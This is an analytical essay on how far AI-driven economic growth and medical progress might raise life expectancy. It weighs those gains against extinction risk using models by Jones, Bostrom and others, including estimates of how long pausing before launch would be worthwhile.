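*The Association Between Income and Life Expectancy in the United States, 2001-2014*, a 2016 study led by the Stanford economist Raj Chetty, combined 1.4 billion tax records with death records. McKnight's Senior Living reports that at age 40, the richest 1 percent of men could expect to live to 87 and the poorest 1 percent to just over 72.

This gap also overstates the effect of money, since a serious illness can make people lose their jobs. To reduce this problem, the researchers used income from two years before for people aged 40 to 62, and income at 61 for older people, but a chronic illness may have kept someone's income low for decades. Habits matter too. CNN Money (2016) reports that poor Americans lived longest in places where people exercised more and smoked less, and that their lifespans were not significantly related to the amount or quality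 of medical care. Between 2001 and 2014, the richest 5 percent gained about three years of life, while the poorest 5 percent gained none.

Lotteries are a better test because luck decides who gets the money. Jetter and his co-authors cite a 2005 study by Mikael Lindahl that found income had a sizeable effect on life expectancy among prize winners. This is good evidence that money can lengthen lives in some circumstances, but one person winning a few thousand dollars is very different from a whole country growing richer.

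Other evidence suggests that the effect weakens at high incomes. *The rising income gradient in life expectancy in Sweden over six decades* finds that the relationship between income and life expectancy at 40 is particularly flat among richer people. Their life expectancy still rose over the decades, especially for men, and the study attributes this to outside factors such as medical technology and healthier habits. Cutler, Deaton and Lleras-Muney (2006) report that health is strongly correlated with income outside the rich countries, while death rates among older people in rich countries have converged since 1970. *Life Expectancy, Income and Long-Term Care*, by Thibault and Ponthieres, finds no Preston curve among countries that spend heavily on care for dependent old people.

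The lifespans of the richest Americans also suggest a limit to how much higher incomes could extend life with existing medicine. A decade of 10 percent annual growth would raise incomes to 2.6 times their current level, and the richest Americans already earn far more than 2.6 times the average. Yet the richest men can expect to live to 87, only about six years longer than the average 40-year-old American in 2024 and perhaps eight years longer than the average man. Even if AI gave every man the lifespan of the richest 1 percent, the gain would be about as large as from halving every death rate.

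### Choosing to spend more on health

People can also buy more health as they get richer, as Hall and Jones argued in 2007. Jones's later model shows how strong this incentive could be. With risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of average consumption, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. A year of life would be worth about $370,000 after ten years of 2 percent growth, and $1.8 million after ten years of 10 percent growth.

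The number of years of life the extra spending would add is much less certain, but American history gives a rough upper estimate. Between 1960 and 2024, health spending rose from 5 to 18 percent of GDP while incomes grew by about 2 percent a year, so spending per person rose roughly thirteenfold. If death rates fell by about 1 percent a year over that period, and spending caused the entire fall, each doubling of spending cut them by about 16 percent.

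If a country spends on health until an extra year of life costs as much as it is worth, health would take up 34 percent of its GDP after a decade of 10 percent growth, compared with 21 percent after a decade of ordinary growth. Death rates would be about 27 percent lower, which would add 3.5 years to life expectancy by the Gompertz formula. If spending caused only half of the past fall in death rates, the gain would be about two years.

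Both figures are on the high side, because the calculation ignores the other consumption that people would have to give up. This omission matters more as the boom continues. After twenty years, the same calculation gives a 46 percent cut in death rates, close to Jones's halving, but health spending would then exceed 60 percent of GDP.

### Booms, slumps and who gets the money

In the short run, health and the economy often move in opposite directions. Between 1929 and 1933 world income per person fell by 3.2 percent a year, yet Prados de la Escosura's index of life expectancy rose by 2.6 percent a year. He attributes the gains of that era largely to cheap improvements in hygiene, which spread even as incomes stagnated.

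Researchers disagree about whether recessions raise or lower death rates. Prados de la Escosura cites a 2020 study suggesting that recessions raise mortality, but also a growing body of research finding that death rates rise in expansions and fall in recessions. During the Great Depression, suicides rose in the United States, but health in general didn't get worse. A recession can therefore kill some of the people it hurts most while the overall death rate falls, and an expansion can do the opposite.

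AI could raise average income while putting many people out of work. Jones's model gives everyone the same consumption, so it can't represent a boom that makes some people poorer. Pritchett and Summers point out that growth that went entirely to the richest 1 percent could raise GDP without improving health. They also cite a study suggesting that average income affects mortality only by reducing poverty or paying for public health services. If so, an AI boom would save few lives unless the money reached poor people or governments spent it on public health services.

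### A decade of fast growth

Ten years of 10 percent growth multiplies income by 2.6, compared with 1.2 for ten years of 2 percent growth, so people end the decade about 2.1 times as rich as they would have been. Growth of 3 percent instead of 2 leaves them only 10 percent richer.

The table applies the estimates above to a poor country with an income of $2,000 per person and a life expectancy of 60, and to a rich country with an income of $60,000 per person. It shows the gain in life expectancy, in years, compared with 2 percent growth. The second row uses Preston's estimate, cited by Pritchett and Summers, that higher living standards caused about half of the 17-year rise in life expectancy in developing countries between 1940 and 1970, when incomes rose by roughly 250 percent.

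| Estimate | Poor country, 10% growth | Poor country, 3% growth | Rich country, 10% growth | Rich country, 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asia, 2000–2022 | 7.7 | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| Preston, 1940–1970 | 5.1 | 0.7 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Pritchett and Summers, five-year changes | 0.7 | 0.1 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Jetter and colleagues, fullest model | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
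| Extra health spending, upper estimate | Not applicable | Not applicable | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The Southeast Asian figures are almost certainly too high. They probably include gains from medical advances that arrived while countries were getting richer. They also assume that each extra $1,000 adds the same number of years, even though the poor country would soon leave the low-income group. The two estimates below one year for the poor country are probably too low because they leave out slow effects. The true figure is probably in between, so two or three years seems a reasonable guess. For the rich country, the estimates range from zero to about four years.

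In poor countries, most of the benefit would go to children. By Pritchett and Summers's estimates, a decade of 10 percent growth would leave child mortality 14 to 26 percent lower than ordinary growth would. They also calculated that 275,000 to 551,000 fewer children would have died in 1990 if incomes in developing countries had grown one percentage point faster in the 1980s.

These gains are small next to the models' assumptions. Even the largest estimate for the rich country is about half of the eight years that halving every American death rate would add, and about a fifth of the extra 20 years in Bostrom's modest case. Growth of 3 percent would add a few months at most. Halving actual death rates raised Jones's cutoff from 4.9 percent to about 12 percent, so a gain of 3.5 years would raise it to about 8 percent if it came at once, and by less if it came gradually over a decade.

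## How much of the gain depends on building the riskiest AI, and on building it soon?

Some of the gain may not depend on advanced AI. A model should credit the AI only with preventing deaths that nothing else would have prevented. If ordinary medicine or a weaker and safer AI would eventually halve death rates too, Jones's cutoff falls from 29 percent to 17 percent or less, depending on how soon that happens. Waiting a year or two would lead to fewer expected deaths than a small extinction risk. If AI would immediately halve all deaths, a year's delay would mean about 31 million more deaths, the same expected toll as a 0.4 percent risk of extinction.

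### Letting the baseline fall

Jones's formula, with risk aversion of 2, also works for baseline death rates other than his constant 1 percent. If the death rate without AI were 0.75 percent, the world without AI would be worth 7/0.0175 − 1/0.0375 = 373.3 instead of 325. Success, with 10 percent growth and a death rate of 0.5 percent, would still be worth 458.0, so the cutoff would be 1 − 373.3/458.0, or 18.5 percent.

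If the baseline were also 0.5 percent, the world without AI would be worth 438.1 and the cutoff would be 4.3 percent. This cutoff is lower than the 4.9 percent for growth alone in Jones's original case, because people who already live longer have more to lose.

Sudden drops in the death rate are unrealistic, so the table also shows gradual ones. In each gradual case, the rate falls to 0.5 percent and stays there. The slowest decline follows the Social Security Trustees' best estimate, and a decline of 1.5 percent a year is the benchmark for ordinary progress.

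| Death rate without the AI | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| Stays at 1 percent forever (Jones) | 29% |
| Falls 0.73 percent a year, halving in 95 years | 17% |
| Falls 1.5 percent a year, halving in 46 years | 12% |
| Falls 3 percent a year, halving in 23 years | 9% |
| Drops at once to 0.75 percent | 18.5% |
| Drops at once to 0.5 percent | 4.3% |

These figures assume that AI lowers the death rate to 0.5 percent and no further. If AI instead halved whatever rate medicine would have reached, for example from 0.75 to 0.375 percent, the cutoff would be 25 percent. The correction is therefore largest if AI would cure the diseases that medicine was going to cure anyway, only sooner.

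The baseline matters less in Bostrom's main case, because 1,400 years is so much more than ordinary medicine would add. If remaining life without superintelligence rose from 40 years to 60, his simple cutoff would only fall from 97 to 96 percent. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the cutoff would fall from 44 to 34 percent. In his modest case, where superintelligence gives people 60 years, raising the baseline from 40 years to 50 would lower the cutoff from 33 to 17 percent.

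### What if death rates fell before launch?

Bostrom also tests the effect of mortality falling before superintelligence is launched. He uses a model of how long to pause once artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities, is ready. He assumes that safety research goes fastest at first, because researchers can study the real system for the first time. In one scenario, AGI is available now and research cuts the remaining risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for five years and 2 percent a year after that.

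The table shows the best length of pause in that scenario. In the two middle columns, the death rate drops to one in 1,400 a year as soon as AGI is ready, the same rate he expects after a successful launch.

| Risk when AGI is ready | Death rate unchanged, 3% discounting | Death rate plummets, 3% discounting | Death rate plummets, 1.5% discounting | Death rate doubles, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
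| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 2.9 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 6.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 24.7 years | 41.2 years | 5.0 years |

Bostrom says that with 3 percent discounting the pauses get longer, "but not dramatically so". That is true when the risk is 20 percent or less, but at 80 percent the best pause nearly triples. He says the effect is limited because most of the safety gains come early and because a 3 percent discount rate makes waiting a significant loss even when hardly anyone dies. The much longer pauses with 1.5 percent discounting reflect both the lower discount rate and the fall in mortality. He doesn't give pauses for the lower rate with today's death rates, so the table can't show how much of the increase comes from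 the fall in mortality.

Waiting to launch could be justified before death rates fell, as long as people were confident that they would. Bostrom imagines a case in which age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years, without AGI. Waiting 50 years would then mean five years at today's risk of death and 45 at a tenth of it, equivalent to 9.5 years at today's risk.

This example treats slower ageing as a lower death rate, which makes it too optimistic for old people. If ageing stopped, people would keep the death rate of their current age. At 2024 American rates, about 16 percent of 50-year-olds would die over the next 45 years, but about 85 percent of people aged 75 to 84 would.

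### Why Bostrom doubts it, and what his critics reply

Bostrom doubts that death rates would fall much before launch, partly because trials are slow. He also thinks a dramatic change around the arrival of AGI would more likely be for the worse. Specialised AI could help people make new biological weapons, run swarms of armed drones or destabilise politics, and rivalry over AI could start a major war. He thinks a medical breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away.

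Trials would slow down a superintelligence's treatments too. If people would accept lightly tested treatments from it, they might also accept some from a weaker system with a good record. So slow trials are more a reason to expect later medical benefits on both paths than to expect a large difference between them.

One reader of Bostrom's paper on LessWrong complained that he models eight scenarios of safety progress in detail but gives no probability that biotechnology will greatly extend lives without superintelligence. The reader considered this the most reasonable alternative. Bostrom replied to a similar comment that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. But he noted that technical progress has been slow so far and that expensive treatments might not reach enough people, and he worried that a nuclear war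 or engineered pandemic could strike during the wait. If people could become safe from both ageing and such disasters, he wrote, the interests of living people would favour a much slower pace.

His simple rule leaves out the chance, p, that other medicine would bring the same 1,400 years just as soon. Including it multiplies the cutoff by 1 − p. A 10 percent chance lowers the cutoff from 97 to 87 percent, and a 50 percent chance lowers it to 49 percent. With 3 percent discounting, the same two chances lower it from 44 percent to 40 and 22 percent, respectively. A small chance of a medical breakthrough therefore has little effect on whether launching now beats never launching, but it has more effect on how long to wait, as the pauses above show.

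### Could a narrower AI deliver the benefits?

Medicine may not need an AI that can do everything. Bostrom mentions two safer possibilities, AI that falls short of AGI and specialised uses of AGI that don't require its full release. A commenter on *The costs of caution*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that society could eventually get the same benefits by stopping AGI and using drugs or other biotechnology to raise human intelligence. The commenter concedes that this would take much longer and that stopping AGI is unlikely.

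Some of the 2026 replies to Bostrom also argue for smarter human researchers and more spending on longevity. Bostrom writes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book calls for a global ban on advanced AI, suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could help humanity build superintelligence safely much later. None of these proposals includes an estimate of how far death rates would fall.

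Jones's halving of death rates is the easier target for a narrower AI, because it doesn't require slower ageing. If AI tools doubled the number of successful drugs, as the earlier generous estimate assumes, death rates would fall by 3 percent a year. That is the 9 percent row in the table of baselines, and in that case general AI would add little further mortality reduction to justify a large risk.

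The main reply is that only general systems can remove the bottlenecks in biology. Amodei expects rapid progress only once "powerful AI" can do the research itself. If he is right, a narrower AI would run out of good targets and data long before it halved death rates.

General AI's advantage over narrower AI would be greatest in understanding disease and smallest in clinical trials. Narrower AI is therefore a serious alternative for halving death rates, but a much weaker one for rejuvenation, because nobody knows what kind of research would achieve that.

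The narrower route has dangers too. An AI trained to design medicines could also help design biological weapons, and restricting a powerful general system to medical work would remove only part of the risk. Gan separates the danger of using a model, which grows with time, from the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Limiting the model's use might reduce the first danger, but the second would remain.

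Jones's formula can include a risk of extinction from narrower AI. Suppose a narrower AI halved the death rate at once, with ordinary economic growth and a 2 percent risk of extinction. General AI would be the better choice only if its own extinction risk were below about 6 percent.

### The price of a year

The number of lives lost to a year's delay depends on how many of the world's 62 million yearly deaths AI would prevent. The table compares that loss with extinction risk, counting every death equally in a world of 8 billion people.

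| Cut in deaths in the first year | Deaths from a year's delay | Extinction risk with the same expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 million | 0.04 percentage points |
| 14% (Amodei's compressed century) | 9 million | 0.11 percentage points |
| 50% (Jones's halving) | 31 million | 0.39 percentage points |
| 97% (Bostrom's main case) | 60 million | 0.75 percentage points |

The two smaller figures count only the first year. If AI cut deaths by 5 percent in its first year, 10 percent in its second and so on up to 50 percent, a one-year delay would postpone every step and lead to about 3 million more deaths in each of ten years, or 31 million in total. A gradual fall in mortality therefore spreads the deaths from delay over time but doesn't reduce their number. If narrower AI had already cut deaths by a fifth, delaying the rest of the 50 percent cut by a year would lead to 19 million more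 deaths instead of 31 million.

If ageing continues, delay does less harm when measured in years of life lost rather than in deaths. Most of the people saved by halving mortality would be old. An 80-year-old would gain about 13 years, while the average living person would lose more than 40 to extinction. Measured this way, a year's delay is as bad as an extinction risk of roughly 0.1 percentage points. This adjustment disappears if AI brings rejuvenation, because an 80-year-old who dies just before launch would then lose as many years as anyone else.

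Delay does more harm in Bostrom's models because he assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year, about three times the actual share of 0.78 percent. If the initial risk is 20 percent and nobody discounts the future, waiting is worthwhile under his formula only when safety research cuts the risk by more than 9 percent a year. With the actual share of deaths, the threshold for the first year of waiting is about 2.7 percent.

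His results are also sensitive to how much people care about future generations. Another reader of the LessWrong version reran the model with an initial risk of 20 percent, falling by 10 percent a year. People who cared only about themselves did best by launching after eight months, which gave them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they gave up a tenth of those years for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years, which would lower the risk at launch from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

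Houlden, who extended Jones's model to cover pauses, also revised his results in favour of waiting. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code and said the corrected version finds that pausing is best in some cases.

### Slowing down by a year or two

Gan describes several proposals from 2026 to slow the most advanced AI. Amodei argued that slower progress could allow an extra year or two for safety research and testing. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developers halted. One of its suggestions is limiting each company to a 1 percent risk of catastrophe per month.

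If AI would immediately halve deaths, delaying it by one to two years would lead to 31 to 62 million more deaths, as many as would be expected from an extinction risk of 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points. Amodei hopes for a century of ordinary progress in ten years, which would cut death rates by 78 percent. Each year of delay would then eventually lead to about 48 million more deaths, and two years to 97 million, still equivalent to only 1.2 percentage points of extinction risk. In Gan's scenario, based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, a year's delay cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent.

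However, the scenario assumes that safety research works, and nobody has measured how well it does. In Gan's model, the limit on monthly risk and the one-year limit on delay can both be met only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes. A pause in which companies did no safety research and used all their computing power to serve customers would do little to improve safety. It would cause fewer deaths than a complete halt, though, because drug developers could keep using the existing models.

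The timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Under Bostrom's assumptions, pausing for the first 1.3 years after AGI is ready cuts the risk by 48 percent, while an equal delay earlier, when the risk falls by 5 percent a year, cuts it by 6 percent. Both delays lose the same number of lives. He therefore favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full release. This advice depends on developers being willing to stop when competition is likely to be fiercest.

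Bostrom also warns that a short pause could become a permanent ban. In his main case, never launching gives up 97 percent of the years that success would bring, so a 1 percent chance of a permanent ban is about as bad as one percentage point of extinction risk, and worse than the deaths during a one-year pause. If AI would only halve death rates, a 40-year-old would lose about 7 of 48 remaining years under a permanent ban, and the same 1 percent chance would be equivalent to only 0.15 percentage points of extinction risk.
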